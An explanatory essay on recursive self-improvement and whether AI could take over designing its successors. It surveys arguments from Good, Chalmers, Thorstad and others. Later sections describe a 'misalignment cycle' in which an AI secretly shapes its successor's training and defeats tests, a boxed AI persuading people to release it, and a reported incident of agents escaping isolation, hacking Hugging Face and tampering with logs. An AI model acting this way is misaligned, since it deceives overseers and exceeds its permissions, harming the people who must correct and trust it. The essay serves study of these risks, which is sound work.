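# The information singularity and whether machines could take over the design of their successors

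## What it would mean for machines to design their successors

The information singularity is a loose name for a supposed point after which machines, rather than people, produce the knowledge that goes into new machines. The term is not standard. Most writers refer instead to the technological singularity, the intelligence explosion or recursive self-improvement, often interchangeably, though it helps to distinguish them. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats the singularity as a hypothetical end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that would lead to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism behind that process.

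In mathematics, a "singularity" is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or otherwise stops behaving in an orderly way. In writing about technology, it roughly means a point past which the usual ways of predicting human affairs would fail, but writers have never settled on one definition. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the possibility of a general artificial intelligence that surpasses human intelligence, without specifying who designs it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, suggested in 2007 that existing definitions contradicted one another, since some extended current trends smoothly into the future while others predicted a sudden upswing, or a future that nobody could predict. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that the world was now in the singularity, which he described as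 part of one long exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

A more definite question behind these uses is whether machines could take over designing the machines that follow them, so that the work no longer needs people. A successor is a system designed wholly or partly by the one before it. What a machine would have to do to design a successor depends on how people make AI systems now.

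### How people make an AI system

The systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products are neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, arranged in layers, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training program, rather than a person, sets these numbers. It feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the word the network predicts next with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly in a direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. People therefore mostly design the procedure that produces the network, and design the network itself only indirectly. The work has six stages, though a laboratory runs several at once and often goes back to an earlier one.

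1. The research idea. Somebody suspects that a different arrangement of the network (its architecture), a different rule for adjusting the numbers (the optimizer) or a new type of practice problem would give a better system. Small experiments come first, because large ones are expensive: researchers train two small networks, one with the change and one without, and compare them.
2. The code. Engineers turn the idea into software that can run on thousands of chips at once, and then look for the mistakes in it.
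3. The data. Teams gather text and images, throw out what is useless or duplicate, and write exercises with answers that a computer can check. Existing AI systems now generate part of this material.
4. The training run. The software works through the data on chips in a data centre, for weeks or months in the case of the largest systems. Processing power for training, testing and running AI systems goes by the name of compute. It is among the largest costs, and a laboratory has only so much of it to divide among its projects. A further round of training usually follows, which rewards the network for solving problems or for giving answers that people prefer.
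5. Testing. Staff measure the result on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a known way of scoring them, and probe it for errors and dangerous abilities. What they find often sends them back to an earlier stage.
6. The decision to release. A person or a committee settles whether the system goes to the public, to a few customers or to nobody.

A machine could take over all or part of any one of the first five stages while people kept doing the rest. The list could also include more hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might advance from human-level ability to far beyond it, says that AI systems could design chips, manufacturing processes and robot bodies for the next generation, as well as architectures and optimizers. It adds that improvement can come through better data, or through many systems that divide the work and specialize.

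Some programs already combine several stages on a small scale. *ReSI* (2026), a paper on self-improvement for safety, describes three of them, The AI Scientist, Agent Laboratory and AI-Researcher, which read the literature, plan and run experiments, interpret the results and write the report. Research judgement means choosing which problems to work on, which results to believe and which direction to take. It is not a separate stage, since it is needed for the first idea and again whenever a test result comes in. A machine that only writes the code it is asked for, even flawlessly, leaves these choices to the people instructing it.

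### Four cases under one name

The term "self-improving machine" covers several situations, which differ in how much of the design work the machine does. In the mildest, a machine gets better at a fixed task. In 2017, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, without any record of human play, and went on to beat both its predecessor AlphaGo and the best chess program of the time. Lara and colleagues count this as an AI improving itself, and in a sense it was. But people had devised the network and the learning procedure, and playing games made AlphaZero no better at devising such procedures.

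A machine may also help people to design its successor. For example, an engineer may have a chatbot write part of the training code for a new model. The engineer still supplies the idea and the judgement, and the chatbot shortens the coding. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports a scale that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses to describe the growth of such help. Before 2023 people wrote all the code. Chatbots then began to assist them, followed by coding agents. (An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions on the way.) Today agents delegate work to other agents. The far end of the scale is agents that design and train their successor models, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop".

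Somewhere along that scale, help becomes design under supervision, where the machine produces the new design and people set the goal and check the outcome. The boundary is not sharp, and researchers have proposed finer gradings. One small example is AIDE², which *ReSI* describes. It redesigns an agent for AI research, and each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. Another is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own orchestration code, the software that directs how it works. Zhang and colleagues stress that it remains tied to outside benchmarks and to criteria that human engineers wrote, so people still determine what counts as better. The scale of the design is also modest, because orchestration code is a small part of what the six stages produce.

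The remaining case is a machine that designs its successor without people. No known system does this. Such a model would pick a research question, write the code, assemble the data, reserve the chips, train and test a new model, and then pass the work on to it. That would be a takeover of design, meaning that people are no longer needed to conceive, build and test the next system. The laboratory's staff could still take part, as long as the work would go on just as well without them.

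### When improvement is recursive

Improvement is recursive when each gain also raises the ability to make further gains. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to build each new version of its system. If version 2 translates better than version 1 but is no more useful for research, version 3 will also take twelve months. If version 2 is a better research assistant, version 3 might take nine months, and if version 3 is better still, version 4 might take seven. A single gain in research ability would not be enough, because if later versions were no better at research than version 2, each would still take nine months.

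*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) further requires in its definition that the system keep a change and that the changed version take part in making the next one. This rules out a chatbot that corrects an answer on a second reading and then starts the next conversation unchanged. Neural architecture search is a less obvious case. A program tries out many network layouts and keeps the best, so a machine does design part of another machine, but the search program itself stays the same. Zhang and colleagues, who follow a distinction by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, class it as weak self-improvement, which works within a fixed method and brings diminishing returns. They judge that no system in use has convincingly gone further and improved its own capacity to improve.

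Even a recursive process does not necessarily accelerate. Each version may be a better researcher than the last but face harder problems, so version 4 could take as long to develop as version 3 did. An intelligence explosion would require at least what *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls "recursive criticality", the condition in which a gain in research ability raises productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

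Recursion also does not require a program that rewrites itself. *From AGI to ASI* describes the "self" in the term as purely structural, meaning only that the process refers back to itself. *Recursive Criticality* likewise allows the improving system to include human researchers, laboratories, compute, evaluation procedures and the organizations that put new models to use. For example, a laboratory's present model might write much of the code for the next one. The present model never changes, and the laboratory may switch it off when its successor arrives, because the loop runs through the laboratory as a whole. Loops that include people are fairly old by this definition, since engineers have used computers for decades to lay out the circuits of new computers, but a loop that could run without people would be new.

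### Design and decision

People do two jobs in such a loop. They work out how to make the next system, and they decide whether to make it, what it is for and whether it goes into use. A takeover of design means that machines do the first job, while a takeover of decision means that people no longer determine what to build, release or stop. One may or may not lead to the other. A city council that commissions a bridge cannot do the engineers' calculations, but it chooses the site, sets the budget and can cancel the project. Much of the disagreement is about whether this kind of authority would survive if the engineers were machines that worked much faster than the council could read.

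Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating work to AI in general does not in itself deprive people of power, since they may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. These safeguards can erode as dependence grows, without any single decisive event. A committee that approves every design because it understands none of them still decides on paper, but it has arguably lost effective control.

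Those who expect an intelligence explosion think that machines will take over the design of their successors and that the resulting progress will probably outrun human control. Sceptics doubt that machines will take over design, because they expect research to grow harder, or chips, data and experiments to run short, before that happens. Defenders of what may be called the tool view, which has roots going back to Ada Lovelace in the nineteenth century, can accept that machines may gain any amount of knowledge and skill. They hold that people will still set the aims and make the final decisions.

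### Early statements of the idea

Samuel Butler raised this worry in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He described machines as a new kingdom of life and people as the makers of their own successors. He noted that machinery already had a part in "begetting machinery", but thought the day when machines could reproduce without human help was very remote. He expected machines to gain supremacy over the world anyway, while people were still designing them.

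Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up this idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He supposed that machines could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, and that at some stage they should be expected to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In another remark that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he considered keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that people would still feel greatly humbled.

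The use of "singularity" in this debate goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In his account of the conversation, Ulam did not mention machines that design machines.

That link came from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, including machine design, and concluded that such machines would design all later ones. The first would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good expected machines to take over design once the first was built, but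 did not assume that people would keep control of them.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularized the idea of the singularity. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the word for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, whether through computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that it might not come, because growth in computing power would level off if people could not automate the design work behind better hardware. Good's proviso did not reassure him, and he wrote that a machine of the kind Good had in mind would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

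## The case that self-designing machines would accelerate beyond human control

People who expect an intelligence explosion usually predict both that machines designing their own successors would improve at an accelerating rate and that people would lose control of them. These predictions need separate arguments, because people can keep control of a fast process or lose control of a slow one.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

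Good put the case for acceleration in a few sentences, which amount to the following steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person in every intellectual activity.
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Therefore there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

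"Better" in step 3 could mean better than people can design, or better than the machine itself. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosophical analysis of Good's argument, connects the two readings. A machine that surpasses people at design can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. If people designed that machine, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself.

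That is still not enough for an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, the next gain is 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as step 3 requires, yet none ever becomes more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Good needs a further premise that rules out gains that shrink in this way. He also has to assume that each machine actually uses its ability to design a better one.

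### How Chalmers fills the gap

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises, each qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

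1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

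Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and designers who have foresight should be able to do it faster. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour here, which lets him set aside whether such a system would be conscious.

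The step from AI to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to get more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction doesn't qualify, because it produces human-level intelligence but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain copying doesn't qualify either, because greater precision stops helping once the copy is accurate. Machine learning does, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's neural networks are made this way, so if one reached human level, this part of the argument would apply to it fairly directly.

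The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on the premise that Good left out. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and that successor can do the same. Gains of 10% double the starting level after eight generations and multiply it a hundredfold after 49. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to take machines far beyond human ability.

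Proportional gains alone do not make progress accelerate. If every generation took five years to build, intelligence would grow by a constant percentage and the hundredfold increase would take about 245 years. To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the human brain, so later generations would take less time than the first.

He also considers the objection that there is no single quantity called intelligence. The argument doesn't require one, as long as some ability, such as programming, makes a system better at building systems with more of that ability. Other abilities might not rise along with it. For example, an explosion in programming skill might bring little improvement in settling social conflicts.

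The support for the proportionality thesis is rather weak. Chalmers observes that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents the computer or produces nothing important. This shows that small differences sometimes matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that the next gain will be as easy to find as the last. Chalmers himself regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

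### The defeaters

A nuclear war or other disaster could set technology back before machines reach the necessary level. Energy, money or other resources could run short, as resources do in most natural feedback loops. People might no longer want to build such systems, or governments might forbid it. The machines might also decline to build successors, because people designed them that way or because they realized that a more capable successor was not in their interest.

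Chalmers thought that a lack of will or deliberate prevention was the most likely of these to stop an explosion, though he did not expect prevention to work indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would probably not block the research, since doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. He also pointed out that a single AI+ that strongly valued creating greater successors might be enough to cause an explosion if it was the first one built, but that others might be able to hold it back if they already existed.

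### Copies, speed and work without rest

The argument so far requires machines that are better designers than people, but another argument requires only machines that are as good. A laboratory can copy a program, unlike a human researcher, onto every chip it has, run it faster and leave it working overnight. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff discussed this in a 1985 paper, which Chalmers credits with both the idea of a growing population of artificial researchers and the argument from speed.

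In 1996 Yudkowsky gave a short version of the argument from speed. He supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that machines of human ability take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so they complete the next two years of work in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky later withdrew the estimate he had drawn from hardware trends. Infinite speed is physically impossible, but Chalmers thinks such a process could go far beyond human speed before it reached a physical limit.

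An example with invented figures shows how copying and speed combine. A laboratory employs 1,000 researchers, who each work 40 hours a week. It develops a program as capable as one of them and has enough chips to run 100,000 copies at human speed. The copies work all 168 hours of the week, so together they do 420 times as much work as the staff. The laboratory could instead run 10,000 copies at ten times human speed. The total work would be the same, but a problem that takes one researcher 42 working weeks would take one copy a single week. If the copies then find a way to run the program on half as much compute, the laboratory can double their number without buying more chips.

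*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many researchers OpenAI's chips could replace. The company can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). In tests of AI research ability, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that took up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction. The calculation assumes that a system with expert research ability would cost no more to run than today's systems. It also measures labour rather than progress, and 20 million researchers would often duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

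### The paper of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* appeared on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration driven by AI, in which advances that would otherwise take years take months or less. This is much more modest than a jump to infinity, and evidence can count for or against it.

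The paper concentrates on software because the feedback is fast. New chips depend on factories that take years to build, but a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once. As the systems improve, the same chips support a larger and more capable automated workforce, which improves the systems again. Chan and colleagues think this loop could become stronger than the older one, in which computers help design better chips, as AI replaces people in a growing share of research. With full automation, even the current rate of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

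Chan and colleagues also consider what might slow the process down. Research could become harder as the easy discoveries run out. Even so, past estimates of the returns to research suggest that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else slowed it. Chan and colleagues warn that this result rests on limited data and simplified models.

Other constraints might well slow or prevent this acceleration. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, a shortage of compute could prevent a software explosion, though the evidence on this is mixed, according to the paper. Text from the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace beyond 2028. AI systems can make their own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but biology may still require slow and costly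 experiments. A training run can take three months or longer, and nobody has direct evidence of how much this would slow progress.

Some research tasks may also resist automation. Tom Davidson, one of the paper's authors, and three other economists and forecasters modeled this possibility for both software and hardware. They found that sufficiently fast automation in both could in principle produce an explosion even if such tasks remained. The model does not establish which tasks will remain or how much they will matter.

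Chan and colleagues conclude that a coherent path to an explosion fits the existing evidence, but that the gains from automation have not yet reached the necessary threshold, though newer systems are probably approaching it. In their supplementary material, they add that the past estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to research may be due to more chips. They also note that economists have tested the underlying models against growth of a few per cent a year, which is a weak basis for predicting growth many times faster. These findings support treating an explosion as a serious possibility, but they do not justify Good's confidence in his conclusion.

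### Why control might go as well

Some people fear that if machines took over the design of their successors, they would then take over decision-making too. Their two main reasons are that people would have too little time to check each new system, and that systems whose aims people did not set would shape their own successors.

A laboratory that needs three months to test each system can keep up with four new ones a year. If a new one arrived every month, the laboratory would have to test less, slow down or hand the testing to other machines. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, argue that competition makes slowing down unattractive. Once machines have shortened the other stages, human review becomes the slowest part of the work, and each hour spent on it puts the company further behind its competitors. Reviewers must then either approve work they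 do not fully understand or give the review to more AI systems. If machines also choose the research questions, people may no longer know what the work is meant to achieve. Chan and colleagues add that people who stop doing the research will gradually lose the expertise they need to find its faults.

The second reason concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Chalmers noted in 2010 that a programmer might write goals directly into some kinds of system, but that a system produced by learning is harder to direct. Its makers can choose the starting point, the learning procedure and what to reward, but they must then hope that the right goals result. Even if the first machine had goals people approved of, its successors might not. In an emergency, for example, it might build a powerful successor without taking the time to get the successor's values right.

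The resulting goals could endanger people without being hostile. Chalmers gives the example of a very powerful system that values scientific progress and is indifferent to human existence. He does not expect people to survive in the long run in a world run by such a system. He also considers a more hopeful possibility, which he traces to Kant, that sufficiently rational beings would also be moral, so an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that a being of any level of intelligence could want almost anything, though he is uncertain.

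Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety research organization, describe a "misalignment cycle" in which an unwanted goal could pass from one generation of AI systems to the next. A system with such a goal, unnoticed by its makers, works on the training of its successor. It alters the training data or the rewards so that the successor shares the goal, and it interferes with the tests that might have revealed this. The company then puts the successor, which is more capable but has the same hidden goal, to work on the next system. The cycle does not require an intelligence explosion, although faster progress would leave less time to interrupt it.

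Nobody has observed a complete cycle, but there is evidence for some of its parts. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Chan and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to complete security tests in isolation from one another. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident shows that present agents can get around the limits people set for them, which the argument requires, but not that they would try to pass their goals on to a successor.

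Chalmers suggests testing early systems in simulated worlds cut off from the real one, which he thinks would reduce the danger for a while. He doubts that this would contain a system far more intelligent than humans. Such a system is useful only if people look at what it produces, and it could use whatever they see to persuade them to release it. He also proposes a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which each early generation has a strong aversion to creating another, so that people can study it before they decide to continue. Both proposals would slow the work down, and Chalmers recognizes that commercial or military competition might lead developers to ignore them.

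Control could also pass from most people to a few. Chan and colleagues warn that a state or company with a lead in AI might become strong enough to escape the checks that rivals, courts and parliaments now place on it. Some people would then still decide what to build and what to stop, but the rest of society would have no say.

### Who expects it soon

Forecasters often predict different events, so their dates are hard to compare. In May 2026 Clark put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement, which would be a full takeover of design, at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). OpenAI has given a target rather than a probability. It says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance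 both deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

Chan and colleagues also mention mid-2028, but for the lesser achievement of AI systems completing research projects that would take a person several months. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete has recently doubled about every three months, and they extend that trend, though they call such extrapolations tentative. A machine that could finish projects of this length might still depend on people to choose them, but they say that even full automation within the next few years is worth taking seriously.

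Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he used the essay, published on 12 September, to call on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with it. Leaders of AI companies know things about their systems that outsiders do not, but they also have a commercial interest in appearing to make rapid progress.

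Some forecasts moved even earlier in November, after the research organization METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

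The size of this revision is a reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group's model had also implied less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that the group now infers from METR's report, and members have not settled why the model was wrong. Their various methods still give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence because Anthropic removed a lot of detail from METR's report before publication. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made checking harder, but said the details might help other developers go faster.

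Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, went further that month. He predicted very rapid progress and a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. In a takeover, AI systems would seize control, which goes beyond designing their successors. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a post of 18 November, the commentator thezvi reports this forecast and agrees that people should prepare for rapid progress in 2027. However, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence in 2027. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

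## The case that there will be no point of takeover

Some people who reject the idea of a takeover point think that machines will not take over the design of their successors, at least for the foreseeable future, because part of the work will stay beyond them. Others think that machines may well end up doing all of it, but so gradually that nobody could say when they took over. The same evidence can support one view and weaken the other. For example, every research task that passes to machines makes a gradual handover more plausible and a permanent human role less so. Many sceptical arguments support neither view directly, because they are about how fast machines would improve rather than who would do the work.

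### Why rapid growth might not last

The philosopher David Thorstad has made perhaps the most detailed case against Good and Chalmers. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then keep improving at an accelerating rate until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

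Ordinary growth would not be enough for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years, which is fast but hardly an explosion. Most models of an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the quantity reaches infinity on a definite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence would grow this way. The first is that a claim this unusual needs unusually strong evidence. He compares it with world population, which grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century. In a famous model from 1960, the population reached infinity by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected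 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find, just as someone fishing in a pond catches the careless fish near the surface first and has to wait longer for the rest. In the 1950s, drug companies obtained more than 40 approvals in the United States for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s they obtained fewer than one. Machines might be better researchers than people, but he thinks they would face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

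A single bottleneck can also stall progress. If machines speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Hardware also faces physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes chips harder to cool. Engineers may find ways around these limits, but progress is likely to slow while they look.

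Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities engineers have been increasing. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times, yet few would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in compute brought only linear gains in performance.

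Later evidence has weakened this last argument the most. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and wrote that nobody had done so. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which has recently doubled every few months, is now an obvious candidate. It does not settle the matter, because the same growth can look exponential on one scale and linear on another, as *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) had already pointed out. In chess, for example, each extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

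Thorstad's other reasons still hold, but they are strongest against growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. The explosion that Chan and colleagues describe, in which years of progress take months, might not need to go much further than that. Machines could also take over design without any acceleration, by doing all the research while progress continued at its present pace.

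Thorstad also criticizes the evidence for an explosion. He argues that Chalmers' comparison between Turing and an average person confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Bostrom's model assumes that improvement becomes easier as machines become more intelligent. He supports this by supposing that a roughly constant effort produced the steady doubling of computing power, but the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

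### Why intelligence might not bring self-improvement

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, expected in 2016 that AI would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He did not expect runaway growth, and thought people might have to program much of the improvement themselves. He gave six arguments, and Yampolskiy (2017) replied to each of them in *The Singularity May Be Near*.

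Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Neural networks had recently become much better at recognizing speech, but this did not improve their learning algorithms, which people still had to work out. People also find it much easier to learn a particular task than to get better at learning in general. Yampolskiy replied that a machine superior to people in every field would also be superior at AI research. That is true by definition, but it does not show that anyone can build such a machine. Yampolskiy conceded that Walsh's objection was probably the strongest of the six.

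Walsh wrote in 2016 that deep learning algorithms had not improved themselves, but this is no longer quite true. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, is sceptical of self-improving AI, but he notes that AlphaEvolve proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some used to train its own language model. He adds that the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes to its own software can make it better at finding further changes. Walsh was right that skill at one task does not automatically bring skill at making improvements, but machines can evidently acquire some of that skill too.

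He also argued that speed is no substitute for intelligence, because a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answered that nobody has tried the experiment, and that an old processor too slow to recognize live speech would be able to if it ran faster. The dog comparison is a fair objection to anyone who expects faster chips alone to produce intelligence, but it doesn't apply to the argument from copying and speed, which starts with a program already as capable as a human researcher.

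Walsh saw no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point, given how often science has shown that people are less special than they thought. Yampolskiy defended the human level by appealing to the Church–Turing thesis, roughly, that a general-purpose computer can compute anything a person can compute by following rules. This reply is weak, since computers have had that ability for decades without an intelligence explosion. A simpler reply is that people do AI research now, so a machine that matches them at it could replace them. That makes the human level important for a takeover of design, though not necessarily for acceleration.

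Walsh's argument from diminishing returns relied partly on the case where each gain is half the one before, so the total never passes a fixed ceiling. He also cited Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that scientists slow down as they go deeper into natural systems because they need more and more specialized knowledge. Yampolskiy pointed out that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This series grows extremely slowly, taking more than 12,000 steps to pass 10. Gains like these would eventually exceed Walsh's ceiling, but they would not amount to an explosion unless the steps also became much faster.

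Walsh's other two arguments rest on limits set by the laws of physics and by problems that no computer can solve, or solve in a reasonable time. Yampolskiy agreed that such limits exist but thought they might be too distant to matter. Walsh himself wrote that there is no reason to suppose human intelligence is close to them. The limits therefore rule out infinite growth, but not a machine that is much better than people at AI research.

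### Machines have long helped to design machines

Computers have helped to design computers for a long time. Since the 1950s, compilers have spared programmers much of the work they once did by translating human-readable code into instructions for a processor. Engineers have also long relied on software to design circuits. On this view, AI that helps to make AI is another step in a familiar process.

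Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* discusses a version of this argument that the software engineer Ramez Naam published in 2010. Naam's example was the chip maker Intel, which uses large teams of people and computers to design its next processors. Faster processors allow more detailed simulations and let the design software take over more of the engineers' work, which helps Intel make even faster processors. Naam regarded such a company as a superhuman intelligence that improves itself. Yet Intel's growth had slowed as it became larger, and so had Google's, because other forces hold back growth even where each improvement helps produce the next.

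Vinding adds that making new machines takes an enormous collection of tools, and human ingenuity is only one of the components. If a million times as many agents suddenly set to work on better software, chip production and energy would soon hold them back. Removing those obstacles would mean advancing the whole economy, so he thinks the real question is whether the economy can grow explosively. He accepts that its growth rate has risen sharply in the past, but recent trends make him doubt that it will do so again.

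If responsibility passes to machines piece by piece, there may be no single event that counts as a takeover. Chinese researchers recently proposed five levels of self-improvement leading to what they call "the last AI built by humans". Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, said in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (October 2026) that the researchers describe a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious last model built by people.

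A gradual handover could still have sudden effects, as Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks shows. If machines do their share of the research almost instantly, doing 90% of it makes the work at most ten times faster, and doing 99% makes it at most a hundred times faster. Once they do all of it, human labour no longer limits the speed, although chips and energy still might. The last few tasks could therefore matter more than all the earlier ones, even if their handover is no more noticeable. A gradual handover is a good reason not to expect a visible moment of takeover, but a much weaker reason to expect a steady pace.

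### One system or a whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a long exchange of blog posts, most from late 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. "Foom" is their word for an extremely rapid rise in a machine's abilities.

Yudkowsky thought comparisons with earlier tools missed what would be new about AI. Programmers can run an optimizing compiler, which makes programs faster, on its own code. This may give them a faster compiler, but it produces the same programs as the old one, so a second round gains nothing. He saw a similar limit in human technology, where each invention makes others possible but the brain that invents stays much the same. He thought an AI that could redesign its own way of thinking would remove this limit, and he expected its abilities to rise within weeks or perhaps a couple of years.

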